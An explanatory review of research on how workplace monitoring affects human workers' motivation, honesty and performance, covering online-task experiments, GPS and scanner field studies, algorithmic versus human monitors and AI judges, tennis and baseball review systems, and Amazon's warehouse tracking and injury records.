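Belot and Schröder suspected that their students arrived late because being checked had offended them. This resentment is hard to separate from people's ordinary weighing of risks, because most monitoring both makes poor work riskier and shows people that someone doubts them. An experiment can come close to separating the two by using a check that people can easily get around, since such a check still shows doubt but adds little risk.

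### A check that anyone could evade

Herz and Zihlmann (2025), in *Adverse effects of control*, hired 693 American workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short jobs. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. Each earned a dollar for about seven minutes' work on 20 pictures of lacrosse matches. For each picture, they either marked it readable and entered five pieces of information from it, or marked it unreadable and went straight to the next one. Two of the 20 were too blurry to read. The instructions promised that the employer would accept all work, so a worker could mark every picture unreadable and still collect the dollar.

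Everyone did a first set of pictures on these terms and was then offered a second set. The terms stayed the same for 350 randomly chosen workers. The other 343 learned that a computer would now count the pictures they marked unreadable, and that they would earn nothing if they marked more than eight. The software only counted clicks, so it was not AI.

Herz and Zihlmann deliberately made this check easy to evade. Workers could collect the dollar without doing the work by marking the pictures readable and typing in nonsense, because the check did not cover the entries. In the inequality m + pF ≥ g, this keeps the expected penalty for careless work, pF, close to zero. If the work still gets worse, the likely reason is a fall in m, the workers' own motivation. With such a weak check, the experiment can't measure the benefit of effective control. Herz and Zihlmann think even a moderately effective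 check would probably improve performance overall.

Both groups did worse on the second set, perhaps because they were bored. Workers without the cap solved 0.8 fewer pictures than before, and workers with it solved 1.5 fewer. The table compares the output of workers with the cap to what it would have been if it had changed only as much as the other group's.

| | Effect of the cap on correct pictures |
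|---|---|
| All workers | −5.5% |
| More motivated half of workers | −8.7% |
| Less motivated half of workers | No clear change |
| Easiest third of pictures | No clear change |
| Middle third of pictures | −8.3% |
| Hardest third of pictures | −20.5% |

On average, capped workers wrongly skipped about 0.3 fewer readable pictures but made about one more error, an increase of 16.8%. An employer who counted only skipped pictures would have concluded that the cap was working.

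The 20.5% drop is small in absolute terms. Without the cap, the average worker would have solved about 1.3 of the six hardest pictures, and with it they solved about a quarter of a picture fewer. The drop was slightly larger, at 0.3 of a picture, on the six pictures of medium difficulty. The loss on hard pictures therefore matters most when hard tasks are worth more than easy ones. Herz and Zihlmann argue that this is often the case, for example when a product is only as good as its most difficult part.

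To sort workers by motivation, the researchers measured how long each one spent on the first set, when nothing obliged them to take care and every extra minute delayed their next paid job. Time is a rough measure, since a slow worker may be conscientious or just inexperienced, and its correlation with performance was only 0.09. Two other signs of motivation gave similar results. Workers who had reopened the instructions during the first set lost 9.6% under the cap, compared with 4.2% for the rest. Those who played or regularly watched lacrosse lost 8.9%, compared with 4.7% for the rest, though that gap could easily be due to chance.

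A rival explanation, based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, is that workers shifted their effort to what the computer counted. But the reported averages imply that, without the cap, a typical worker would have wrongly skipped only one or two readable pictures. Adding the two blurry ones brings the total to three or four, far below eight. Most workers could have carried on as before without risking their dollar, which suggests that they were reacting to the existence of the cap rather than its terms.

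It is less clear why they reacted. Herz and Zihlmann suggest that a rule introduced in the middle of a job can look like distrust, as a minimum did in Falk and Kosfeld's game, but their results can't confirm this. They also warn that people who join a firm where such a rule already exists may not mind it.

### Feeling less responsible

Chase Thiel, a business ethics researcher at the University of Wyoming, and his colleagues have a different explanation for why people's own motivation might fall. In *Stripped of Agency*, they argue that monitored people feel less in control of their actions and therefore less responsible for them. Someone who knows that cameras are there to prevent theft may feel that preventing it is no longer their responsibility.

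Mellor (2022), in *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off*, describes a survey of about 100 employees in which monitored employees were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. The researchers then gave 200 American employees a series of tasks and told some of them they would be under electronic surveillance. Those employees were more likely to cheat and to hold the person overseeing the surveillance responsible for their own conduct.

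The experiment is stronger evidence than the survey, which relied on self-reports and could show only a correlation. Employees who are angry with their employer may both notice more monitoring and admit to more misconduct. People may also hide their misconduct from a survey, and monitored staff have the most to fear from admitting it, so the survey may understate the difference.

Neither Mellor's article nor Thiel's interview in BRINK News, *Are You Happy to Be Electronically Monitored by Your Company?*, gives the size of either effect. Thiel speaks of a "strong correlation" between monitoring and misconduct, but Siegel and colleagues' average of 0.09 across 11 samples is a better guide to a typical workplace. Thiel also says his team looked at monitoring in general, so the findings do not distinguish AI from an ordinary camera.

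Monitoring had less effect on employees who thought their organisation treated them fairly. They were less likely to feel that they had lost control, and so less likely to misbehave. This supports Tyler's argument that fair procedures matter, but fairness did not make monitoring harmless. The researchers wrote in an article for managers, reposted by EQ Consultants as *Monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules*, that monitoring will probably always reduce people's sense of responsibility to some extent.

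Workers can also see a manager as fair without being treated well. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) is the only experiment here that involved AI. Players of the video game Minecraft made iron pickaxes in three ten-minute rounds while an on-screen manager watched, rated their work and set their pay. Players who thought the manager was fairer were more motivated, whether it was a person or an AI. Those managed by AI stayed motivated even though they earned less. An employer might therefore keep workers motivated by making a system look fair, without treating anyone better.

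### When a warning works

A larger test of dishonesty at work reached a different result from Thiel's experiment. In *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2021) hired people on an online marketplace to type information into websites' contact pages. Workers could earn a bonus by also phoning the websites' owners. The researchers secretly ran all the websites and phone lines, so they could see without AI who had skipped the work and who had claimed a bonus for calls they never made.

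Some workers received a message about the employer's code of ethics, some a message about its social and environmental commitments, and some neither. In each group, the researchers told some workers that their work might be monitored. Each message reduced misconduct on its own, and so did the warning. Even an implausible warning helped, though less reliably. But among workers who had been warned about monitoring, the messages reduced misconduct very little further.

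Burbano and Chiles interpret this as crowding out. They think the warning made workers feel less trusted, and that workers who felt less trusted did not adopt the employer's values as their own. A simpler possibility is that the warning and the message stop the same workers from cheating. Suppose that 30 of 100 workers cheat, 20 of them would stop after either a warning or a message, and the other 10 would ignore both. Either measure alone would leave 10 cheating, and so would both together, even if the warning did not harm anyone's values. The workers' answers about trust favour crowding out, but the researchers call this evidence suggestive.

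The results differ from Thiel's on the most practical question, whether telling people about monitoring makes them more or less honest. The warning may have mattered more in the gig job because workers there could lose pay, while workers who face no penalty react only to the insult of being monitored. This is a guess, since the two studies differ in many other ways. Even in the gig experiment, the warning replaced some of the benefit of appealing to shared values, so an employer who already makes a convincing appeal gains less from adding monitoring.

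### The best salespeople

The experiments so far used short tasks and people who barely knew their employer. *Is IT That You Can't Learn, Or You Won't Learn* (Lu, Bellos and colleagues, 2026) studied the permanent sales staff of a Chinese company that supplies baby products to shops. In 2019 the company gave the staff phones that used GPS to record how often they visited each shop and how long they stayed. It told them about the tracking, which did not need AI. A technical fault delayed some of the phones, so the researchers could compare tracked and untracked salespeople over the same months.

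Tracked salespeople almost immediately made more visits, stayed longer and did a wider range of tasks at each shop. Sales rose by about 4.75%, according to George Mason University's *Are salespeople more effective when they're being monitored?* Lu and colleagues found that weak performers improved the most, mainly by working harder rather than by becoming more skilled. The best performers sold less than before.

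The top sellers also visited more shops. They had built up successful routines before the phones arrived, and the extra visits spread their time over less profitable customers. Brad Greenwood, one of the researchers, thinks they were guessing what the company wanted to see and doing that instead of their job. The result looks more like the shifting of effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom described than the crowding out that Lu and colleagues discuss, because a salesperson who had lost the will to work would make fewer visits.

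It is also unclear how far down the ranking the losses went. The 2022 working paper by Lu and colleagues reports harm only to "extreme high performers", while the published version refers to high performers. Exceptional sellers tend to slip back towards the average with or without GPS, because their records are partly luck. Comparing them with equally successful colleagues who were still waiting for a phone would remove most of this problem.

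If monitoring helps some people and hurts others, a manager might do better by choosing whom to monitor. De Rochambeau (2017), in *Monitoring and Intrinsic Motivation*, offered trucking companies in Liberia free GPS devices for randomly selected trucks. Monitored drivers' average speed rose by 58%, without more accidents. Managers chose to put the devices on the drivers they trusted least. The devices did harm among drivers at the margin, whose own motivation was presumably stronger. Like the German bakery's regional managers, these managers seem to have known fairly well where control would help.

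### Trousers and jackets

Motivation may depend on the job as well as the person. In *A Numbers Game*, Ranganathan and Benson (2020) studied a factory in India where 1,647 people worked on 12 lines, nine making trousers and three making jackets. In late 2012, managers put electronic scanners on two trouser lines and one jacket line, choosing those closest to the offices of the engineers who maintained the devices. The system did not use AI. Workers scanned a radio tag on each garment before starting on it, and a screen showed them how many pieces they had done and their efficiency.

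Efficiency is the time a job should take divided by the time it does take. If a garment should take 30 minutes and takes 50, efficiency is 60%.

| Average efficiency | Before the scanners | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trouser lines with scanners | 64.2% | 73.0% |
| Trouser lines without | 59.4% | 60.1% |
| Jacket line with scanners | 68.8% | 63.9% |
| Jacket lines without | 57.5% | 62.1% |

Compared with lines without scanners, efficiency rose by 8.1 percentage points on trousers and fell by 9.4 on jackets. Across all 12 lines, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. A researcher who saw only that average would have concluded, as the meta-analyses did, that electronic monitoring makes no difference.

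Nobody rewarded or punished workers for their numbers. They earned a fixed daily wage, supervisors still walked the lines and shouted, and nobody had downloaded the individual data until the researchers asked for it. Workers knew this, so fear of a penalty probably doesn't explain either change.

Ranganathan and a research assistant spent a year in the factory, talking to workers about the devices. Many trouser workers found their work monotonous and had turned the screen into a private game, trying to beat their own score. They often aimed for 100%, although the engineers expected only 80%. Jacket workers tended to see their work as a craft. A single wrinkle could send a piece back, and the device's count of pieces left out most of what they took pride in. One jacket worker called the device a "watchman machine".

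The trouser workers' reaction is the opposite of crowding out, because a machine gave them a reason of their own to do dull work faster. But that reason came from an outside measurement, and they might stop treating the work as a game if the screen were turned off.

The jacket result is weaker than it looks because only one jacket line received scanners, so a new supervisor or a difficult order on that line could have had the same effect. The estimated fall of 9.4 points also probably exaggerates the harm, because most of the line's efficiency lead over the other two jacket lines had gone before the scanners arrived. In the paper's monthly figures, that lead had averaged about 11 points since 2009, but it averaged only about 3 points over the last 12 months before the scanners, mostly because of one unusual month, and about 2 points afterwards.

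Comparing operations within the trouser lines gives better evidence. On operations that should take 45 seconds or less, such as sewing in a washing label, the scanners raised efficiency by about 5 points, though this result falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. On longer operations, such as attaching a waistband, they lowered it by about 4 points. The factory assigned new staff to whatever job was vacant, so workers on simple and complex jobs had similar skills and experience. The difference therefore probably comes from the work itself.

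The company's managers later acted on this pattern by moving the devices from the jacket lines to trouser lines in other factories, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Good and Bad of Measuring Worker Output in Real Time* (2020).

### Who loses, and at what kind of work?

| Study | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Herz and Zihlmann | Fewer readable pictures skipped | Accuracy, mostly among motivated workers and on harder pictures |
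| Thiel and colleagues | Nothing reported | Honesty, mostly among people who felt unfairly treated |
| Lu and colleagues | Sales by weak performers | Sales by top performers |
| Ranganathan and Benson | Speed on simple operations | Speed on complex operations |

The studies agree most on how the effect of monitoring depends on the kind of work. The picture and garment studies both show monitoring doing more harm on difficult tasks than on easy ones. The sales study did not compare tasks, but a salesperson's job, with several tasks in each of many shops, is more like the difficult garment work, such as a jacket, than the easy work, such as a washing label.

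The two studies agree less about whose work suffers under monitoring. Performance fell most among motivated workers in the picture experiment and fell among the best sellers in the GPS study. These are different groups, since someone can try hard and perform badly, or sell a great deal without caring much about the company. In both studies, though, monitoring narrowed the range of performance. The cap on skipped pictures left fewer very poor and very good workers, and GPS tracking raised the performance of the weakest sellers and lowered that of the strongest. A firm that mainly needs to prevent bad work might accept that trade, but one that depends on a few excellent people should not.

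The studies differ most on why performance fell. Only the picture experiment and Thiel's work fit the idea that people cared less about doing the right thing. The top sellers worked harder at the wrong things, and the jacket workers were discouraged by a number they thought misrepresented their work. These causes call for different remedies. A salesperson who is guessing what the company wants needs to hear that the number of visits doesn't matter, whereas a worker who feels distrusted may be happier with no count.

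### What would count against crowding out?

If monitoring weakens people's own motivation, they should do worse on the parts of a job that nobody checks. *Conspicuous monitoring and remote work* (Jensen, Lyons and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya that made monitors' activity more visible to remote workers, without changing the workers' pay or the technology. Performance improved on parts of the task that earned no pay, which counts against a general loss of goodwill. The evidence would be stronger if workers had been sure that nobody could see those parts, because a visible monitor may make people think that everything is being checked.

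The choice of task can also bias the evidence. Boly (2011), in *On the incentive effects of monitoring*, points out that many experiments on crowding out ask people to choose a number to represent effort, which few would do for its own sake. If people had no interest in the task to begin with, monitoring can't reduce it, and what looks like lost interest might only be annoyance with the other player. In Boly's own experiments, which used a real task, monitoring raised performance. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the same kind of number-choosing game as Falk and Kosfeld, with 476 participants, so this objection also applies to the small hidden costs they found.

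Crowding out would also look less likely if performance returned to its starting level once a check ended. Hand-washing fell after hospitals dropped their badges, which suggests crowding out, though the fall has several possible causes. Herz and Zihlmann could have tested this cheaply by adding a third set of pictures with no cap. If the motivated workers had returned to their old accuracy, it would have shown that the cap offended them only while it was in place.

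Measures of effort may miss some of the harm monitoring does, because workers can quit. Cai, Luo and Wang (2025), in *Money or Monitoring*, report that closer monitoring of workers in China improved the quality of their work but also made them more likely to quit. If the most conscientious workers quit first, a firm's staff could become less motivated on average even though monitoring had not changed anyone's attitude to the work. Average motivation would instead rise if the careless quit first.

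## Does it matter whether the watcher is a machine or a person?

Most experiments so far have compared people under monitoring with people under less of it or none, and on average the difference in performance was close to zero. Employers often face a different choice, which is whether to replace a person who already checks the work with much cheaper software. In one experiment on writing captions, three graduate students spent an average of 54 hours each grading the captions, for a total of $6,480. A language model graded the same captions for $11.67, plus about a day of a researcher's time. Savings that large make it important to know whether people behave differently when a machine checks their work.

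### Two sets of experiments with opposite results

In *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, Raveendhran and Fast (2021) ran five experiments on whether people would accept tracking at work. Software always collected the data, but participants learned either that an algorithm alone would analyse it or that a human analyst would be involved.

In one experiment, 117 students chose how an app would track them during a practice test, and 79% picked the version run entirely by an algorithm. In another, 215 MBA students rated two job offers that differed only in whether an algorithm or a human analysed data from badges recording employees' social interactions. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average likelihood of accepting was 3.5 with the algorithm and 2.7 with the human. They also expected to feel freer and worry less about other people's opinions under the algorithm. Raveendhran and Fast conclude that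 people find tracking by technology alone less judgmental.

People still preferred no tracking at all. In a later experiment, 82% of those who imagined a company without tracking liked their situation, compared with 47% of those who imagined tracking by an algorithm and about 41% of those who imagined tracking by a person.

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, reached the opposite conclusion in four studies. In one, 157 students on a video call worked in groups to brainstorm themes for a theme park. The researchers told some students that a research assistant was monitoring their ideas and told the rest that an AI was. After three minutes, every group heard that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then had five minutes alone to invent attractions for the park. Students told that an AI was monitoring them came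 up with 6.1 attractions on average, compared with 8.4 for those told it was an assistant. Afterwards, 31% of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of the assistant group.

The researchers simulated the AI with an account called "AI Technology Feed", which joined the call and sent the same complaint however many ideas a group had. The comparison was uneven, because the assistant came in and spoke while the "AI" sent text. When both sent text in a further study with 117 students, the gap narrowed to 6.2 ideas under the "AI" against 7.7 under the assistant. Students under the "AI" felt less free, but those who felt less free did not produce fewer ideas, so a loss of autonomy doesn't explain the difference. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people may find an AI monitor unsettling or distracting.

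Neither study had a group without monitoring. The AI may have discouraged students, or the assistant may have spurred them on.

### Watching and judging

The purpose of the monitoring explains part of the disagreement. Each team ran a study in which people imagined a job and read either that the monitoring was meant only to help them improve or that it would be used to assess them. Schlund and Zitek's 814 participants imagined selling by telephone, and Raveendhran and Fast's 1,101 imagined training new staff while wearing a tracking badge. Averages below are on scales from 1 to 7.

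| | To help: algorithm | To help: person | To assess: algorithm | To assess: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to accept tracking (Raveendhran and Fast) | 3.28 | 2.81 | 2.91 | 2.59 |
| Feeling of autonomy (Schlund and Zitek) | 3.18 | 3.03 | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Intention to quit (Schlund and Zitek) | 4.34 | 4.55 | 5.20 | 4.92 |

When the monitoring was only meant to help people, the results of both studies lean towards the algorithm, although Schlund and Zitek's differences are small enough to be due to chance. When it was meant to assess them, the results conflict. Raveendhran and Fast's participants still preferred the algorithm, while Schlund and Zitek's felt less free under it than under a person.

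The studies' wording may explain some of this. Raveendhran and Fast's participants read that an algorithm would analyse the data and that the company would use it for personnel decisions, so they could picture a manager weighing the numbers. Schlund and Zitek's participants read that an algorithm would analyse their calls to evaluate their performance. People may not mind software watching them as long as a person does the judging. This is a guess, because no experiment has varied who watches and who judges separately.

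Schlund and Zitek's own explanation is that people doubt an algorithm can take circumstances into account. The Domino's drivers who lost points for braking to avoid a collision had that complaint. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, found something similar when they surveyed 435 European crowdworkers, who do short jobs through online platforms, three times. Workers who perceived more algorithmic surveillance had less trust, saw less fairness and worried more about privacy. These attitudes were linked to whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it. Among workers who thought the system took their actions out of context, surveillance was more strongly linked to lower trust and perceived fairness, but less strongly linked to privacy worries.

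Repeated surveys help show which attitudes came first, but a worker who already distrusts a platform may also notice more surveillance. The survey measured intentions rather than conduct and had no comparison group of workers under human supervisors.

In their experiments, Raveendhran and Fast mostly asked people what they would accept before they had worked under the system. They acknowledge that, over time, people may stop noticing who is tracking them. Schlund and Zitek's theme-park studies measured work done under monitoring, if only for a few minutes. An employer could therefore replace a supervisor with software, meet little protest, and still get worse work.

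### Language models as managers

Schlund and Zitek ran their studies before the release of ChatGPT, and Raveendhran and Fast published theirs in 2021, so their participants were reacting to an older idea of what algorithms can do. There is less research on language-model managers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2024 field experiment with online workers that found no significant differences between AI and human management in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or willingness to work for the manager again. In a survey from the same research, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. The Minecraft experiment, in which players under an AI manager stayed motivated on lower pay, also suggests that people mind an AI manager less when they work under one than when they imagine it.

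The review also covers five studies in which people reported lower status and more negative emotions under algorithmic management. Some participants took live instructions and feedback from a manager built on GPT-3, a much weaker model than current ones. Someone can feel demeaned by taking orders from software and still do a short paid task properly, especially if they will never see that manager again.

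People in permanent jobs can't walk away as easily. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers' accounts of AI at work, found that when AI took on a manager's role, following its assignments became the default and departing from them became difficult. Managers saw refusal as a disruption to work that other people depended on. Workers lower down saw the system mainly through their own tasks, and complying could feel like taking direction from something they had little part in shaping. They needed ways to question the system's decisions and discuss them with colleagues. Without those, they may follow assignments only because refusing is hard, and managers would see the same smooth coordination as if workers were following them willingly.

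### Writing for an AI judge

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, used a real language model as the judge. In November 2024 they paid 208 Americans on Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, to write captions for 20 photographs. They told about half that ChatGPT would judge the captions, and the rest that a person would. Captions had to be 150 to 400 characters long and were to be judged on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were. A caption in the top 30% for its picture earned a dollar. The share of winners was the same in both groups, so nobody had a reason to put in less effort in the expectation of a lenient judge.

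Whatever participants had been told, both GPT-4o, then the most advanced model in ChatGPT, and three graduate students graded every caption.

| | Expected a person | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o's average grade, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
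| Graduate students' average grade, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected an AI judge wrote longer captions in less time, but the two judges disagreed about whether their captions were better. The graduate students gave about one extra point for every 100 characters, so the AI group's 22 extra characters should have earned it about 0.22 points. It scored only 0.10 higher, which means its captions were about 0.12 points worse than captions of the same length from the other group. Adjusting for length in this way, Almog and his co-authors estimated that quality fell by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, depending on the grader and method.

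Whether this counts as worse work depends on what the employer wants. Expecting an AI judge made people write more, so adjusting for length removes part of the effect. An employer who shared the graduate students' taste would have got slightly better captions in less time, while one who needed short, careful descriptions would have got more padding.

The rise in pasted text is a sign that people were using outside help, such as ChatGPT itself. Pasting doesn't explain the drop in quality, because pasted captions tended to score higher. The size of the rise is also uncertain. The gap of 9.7 percentage points is about 200 captions, as many as ten people would produce by pasting all of theirs. Twenty-six participants pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, so a few more habitual pasters in one group than in the other could account for much of the gap.

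The researchers also asked participants how happy they felt, apart from the money, when their judge gave them a high score. The average was 4.41 out of 5 for those with a human judge and 4.09 for those with ChatGPT. If people work partly for someone's approval, an AI judge may take away some of their motivation even if they don't resent being judged by it.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones could change these results in either direction. People have less reason to pad their writing or paste in machine-written text if they think the judge can recognise it. But newer models write better captions, which makes pasting more tempting. Participants in this experiment knew little more about their judge than its name, so their behaviour depended on what they believed about ChatGPT in 2024. A firm that installed a better judge without telling staff how it differed might see no change in their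 behaviour.

### Lying to a machine

People may also be more willing to lie to a machine. For *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2018), later published in *Management Science*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche asked 468 students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results. Each winning toss paid two Swiss francs, and nobody could check the reports. Some students reported to a person by voice call or text chat, while others filled in an online form or answered a recorded voice. The study ran in 2013 and 2014 and did not use AI.

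Honest students should win half their tosses on average. If people misreport a share c of their losing tosses, the share of wins they report, r, is ½ + ½c, so

c = 2r − 1

Students who used the form reported about 61.7% wins, which implies that they lied about 23.4% of their losing tosses.

| How students reported | Estimated share of losing tosses misreported |
|---|---|
| Voice call with a person | 7.6% |
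| Text chat with a person | 11.8% |
| Recorded voice | 20.2% |
| Online form | 23.4% |

In a summary of the research, the University of Michigan School of Information combines these into 9% for people and 22% for machines and describes them as the proportion of participants who cheated, but they are proportions of losing tosses. The experiment can't show how many people cheated, because one person lying about every toss can produce the same average as several people lying about one or two.

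The person on the call had no more information about the tosses than the form did and could not punish anyone, so the students seem to have been reluctant to look dishonest to another person. Consistent with this, 8.4% of students who reported to a person claimed eight or more wins, compared with 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. If everyone had been honest, 5.5% would have done so by chance. Claims of six or seven wins, which look less suspicious, were about equally common in both groups.

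In a second experiment, a new group of students chose between a call and the form, and about half chose each. Students were about four percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win they had reported in an earlier round, which suggests that people who intended to cheat preferred the machine.

Raveendhran and Fast found that people accept tracking by software because they feel less judged by it. The coin-toss experiments suggest that feeling less judged also makes it easier to cheat. Staff may therefore welcome software in place of a supervisor for the same reason that they would find it easier to cheat.

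The inequality m + pF ≥ g can include this effect by adding s, the discomfort of breaking a rule in front of someone. A worker then complies if

m + s + pF ≥ g

Suppose a worker has no motivation of their own to follow a rule, gains 10 from breaking it and faces a penalty of 40 if caught. A supervisor who catches one breach in ten creates an expected penalty of 4. If the worker also minds being seen by the supervisor, and this adds a deterrent s of 7, the total is 11, which exceeds the gain, so the worker complies. Software that catches one breach in five creates an expected penalty of 8, but if the worker doesn't mind being seen by software, s is zero and the worker breaks the rule. The software would have to catch at least one breach in four to get the worker to comply.

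These numbers are invented, and s may not fall to zero in practice. If a manager reads the software's reports, workers still have someone to be embarrassed in front of. Some machines may have a similar effect. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites experiments in which people cheated less in front of a robot or a digital avatar than when alone, as long as it showed some awareness of the situation, even though it could not intervene. A chatbot that asks a follow-up question might show such awareness, unlike a recorded voice.

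### Umpires whom a machine can overrule

Professional tennis offers evidence from skilled officials over many years. In 2006, the sport began to let players challenge officials' line calls. After a challenge, Hawk-Eye, ball-tracking software from well before modern AI, uses camera footage to reconstruct where the ball landed. The result is shown to the whole stadium and can overturn the call. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared officials' original calls in 109 men's matches before challenges began and 589 afterwards. Hawk-Eye had already recorded the ball in the earlier matches, so the researchers could check both sets of calls against the same standard.

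Before challenges began, officials wrongly called "in" on about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line. Afterwards, that rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, while wrong "out" calls on balls that landed up to 20 millimetres inside fell by 4.1 points. Overall accuracy within 100 millimetres of the line did not clearly change. Knowing that a machine would catch their mistakes doesn't seem to have made officials less careful.

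Officials shifted towards wrong "in" calls, which are less trouble to correct under the rules than wrong "out" calls. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the point is over. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue about that too. Within a single match, officials also moved away from whichever kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed, and did so more strongly after a wrong "out".

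This resembles the truck drivers who kept to their hours and drove faster, since in both cases people adjusted to what enforcement penalized. The officials weren't gaming the system, because they had no way of raising a score and were partly guessing on balls that close to the line. The comparison is weakened by the fact that tournaments did not adopt challenges at random. When the researchers looked only at events they could observe both before and after adoption, the shift was about 30% smaller and could have been due to chance. They also can't say whether officials were responding to a machine or just to having their calls checked, because there was no comparable human review.

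Major League Baseball adopted a similar system in 2026. The umpire still decides whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, the area over home plate where a pitch counts as a strike, but players can appeal to a camera system whose ruling is final. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed about 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to 2026 and 8,447 challenges, 54% of which succeeded. In 2026, umpires' calls moved closer to the machine's strike zone than the earlier trend would predict. But the league had also redefined the zone for the system, so umpires may have been following the new definition rather than reacting to the prospect of correction.

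After a successful challenge, umpires changed how they called pitches near the same edge of the zone, but the change did not consistently last into the next game. That looks a little like the hospital staff who washed their hands less once the observer had left, except that in baseball the machine was still there in the next game. Umpires may have overreacted to one public mistake and then gone back to a sensible judgment. Players also left many wrong calls unchallenged, so umpires were corrected on only some of their mistakes. To find out whether umpires have learned anything that would last without the system, researchers would need to see how they call pitches in games where nobody can challenge.

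## What has continuous tracking produced in warehouses and delivery?

Amazon's warehouse systems time nearly every item a worker handles, throughout every shift, whereas a machine corrects a tennis official on a few calls in a match. Amazon is the best-documented case of such tracking, partly because it employed 39% of American warehouse workers in 2024 and partly because unions, regulators and senators have all investigated it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from one side or the other of a dispute.

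The fullest account is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), by the majority staff of the Senate's health and labor committee (HELP) under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. The staff interviewed 135 workers and collected more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from them, but only 285 documents from Amazon. Workers with a grievance are more likely to come forward, and Amazon points out in its reply that 135 people are a tiny share of its 800,000 American employees. The interviews are good evidence of how the system can work but weak evidence of how often it works that way.

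### What the scanner counts

Workers in Amazon's larger warehouses scan a barcode each time they shelve, fetch or pack an item. Software calculates three measures from the times of these scans, using only counting and subtraction, which does not require AI.

| Measure | What it records | Examples from workers |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Items handled per hour | Up to 350 for shelving, 450 for fetching and 600 for sealing small packages |
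| Takt time | Average seconds between scans | 7 seconds in one job, 13 in another |
| Idle time | Time without work that nobody has accounted for | 34 minutes in one morning |

A rate of 600 packages an hour means one every six seconds, or 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break. The worker with a 13-second takt time said that toilet trips, machine faults and conversations with colleagues counted towards his average. If he spends five minutes of an hour in the toilet, he has to average just under 12 seconds a scan for the rest of that hour to catch up. Another worker had 37 seconds to pack a box, whether it held one item or 30.

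Amazon has repeatedly denied that it sets quotas, though in 2020 it described "target performance expectations" to members of Congress. In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon says it bases these expectations on what the team at each site achieves in a given week, adjusted for the season, and that the vast majority of workers meet them.

### From a slow week to a warning

Each week, Amazon compares workers with others doing the same job in the same building and may discipline the slowest 5%. Repeated discipline leads to dismissal, although Amazon told the Senate HELP Committee that this is very rare. The rule covers only entry-level staff in certain jobs who have worked at least 160 hours.

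If everyone on a floor worked 10% faster, the same people would still be in the slowest 5%, so workers can't protect themselves as a group by speeding up. This mattered less in 2020 because Amazon's system picked out people in the bottom 5% only if they were also working at half the expected rate or less. If Amazon expected 300 items an hour, that would mean 150 or fewer, which would spare most slow workers. The Committee did not learn whether this condition still applies, and workers may not know either. One described "an existential dread about rate when you don't know what it is".

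In November 2020, Amazon told members of Congress that "time off task" began to accumulate after five minutes without a scan, unless there was a planned reason for the gap. By June 2024, the term covered only workers with more than an hour of unexplained idle time in a shift, so accounts that count any five-minute gap as time off task are out of date.

A worker can still get a warning for less than an hour of idle time. In December 2023, one worker was idle for 48 minutes in under five hours and explained that they had needed the toilet several times. The manager who reviewed the flag excused 14 minutes for walking there and back in a warehouse of about a million square feet, and issued a written warning for the other 34.

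These reviews sometimes come more than ten days after the event, when few people could remember why they stopped scanning at a particular moment. Some workers have started to monitor themselves in response. One keeps a timer running on a watch, and another carries a notebook.

### How many people get hurt?

American employers must record work injuries that need more than first aid or keep someone from their normal duties. Larger warehouses send these records each year to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator. Both sides use these filings and disagree mainly about which comparison is right.

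| Group, 2023 | Recorded injuries per 100 full-time workers |
|---|---|
| Amazon warehouses | 6.5 |
| All US warehouses with at least 1,000 employees | 5.4 |
| All US warehouses | 4.8 |
| US warehouses not run by Amazon | 3.7 |

Amazon prefers the second row because the buildings it includes in this comparison average 1,400 employees. But Amazon employs nearly 80% of the people who work in warehouses of that size, so the comparison is largely between Amazon and itself. The last row comes from *Failure to Deliver* (2025), a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a group of unions that wants Amazon's workers to organise. It uses the same public filings and better shows whether Amazon differs from other employers. In courier and express delivery, Amazon does better than the industry average, with 6.3 injuries per 100 workers in 2023 against 9.7.

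Amazon's injury rate has fallen, but the size of the fall depends on the starting year. The company measures from 2019, when its warehouses recorded 9.0 injuries per 100 workers, the highest rate in the years the Committee examined. The 2023 rate was 27% lower than in 2019, but only about 10% lower than in 2017.

The kind of injury also changed. The Strategic Organizing Center divides injuries at all of Amazon's warehouse and delivery sites into those that kept people off work, those that led to lighter duties, and the rest.

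| Injuries per 100 full-time workers | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time off work | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Lighter duties | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Other recorded cases | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total | 6.6 | 6.0 |

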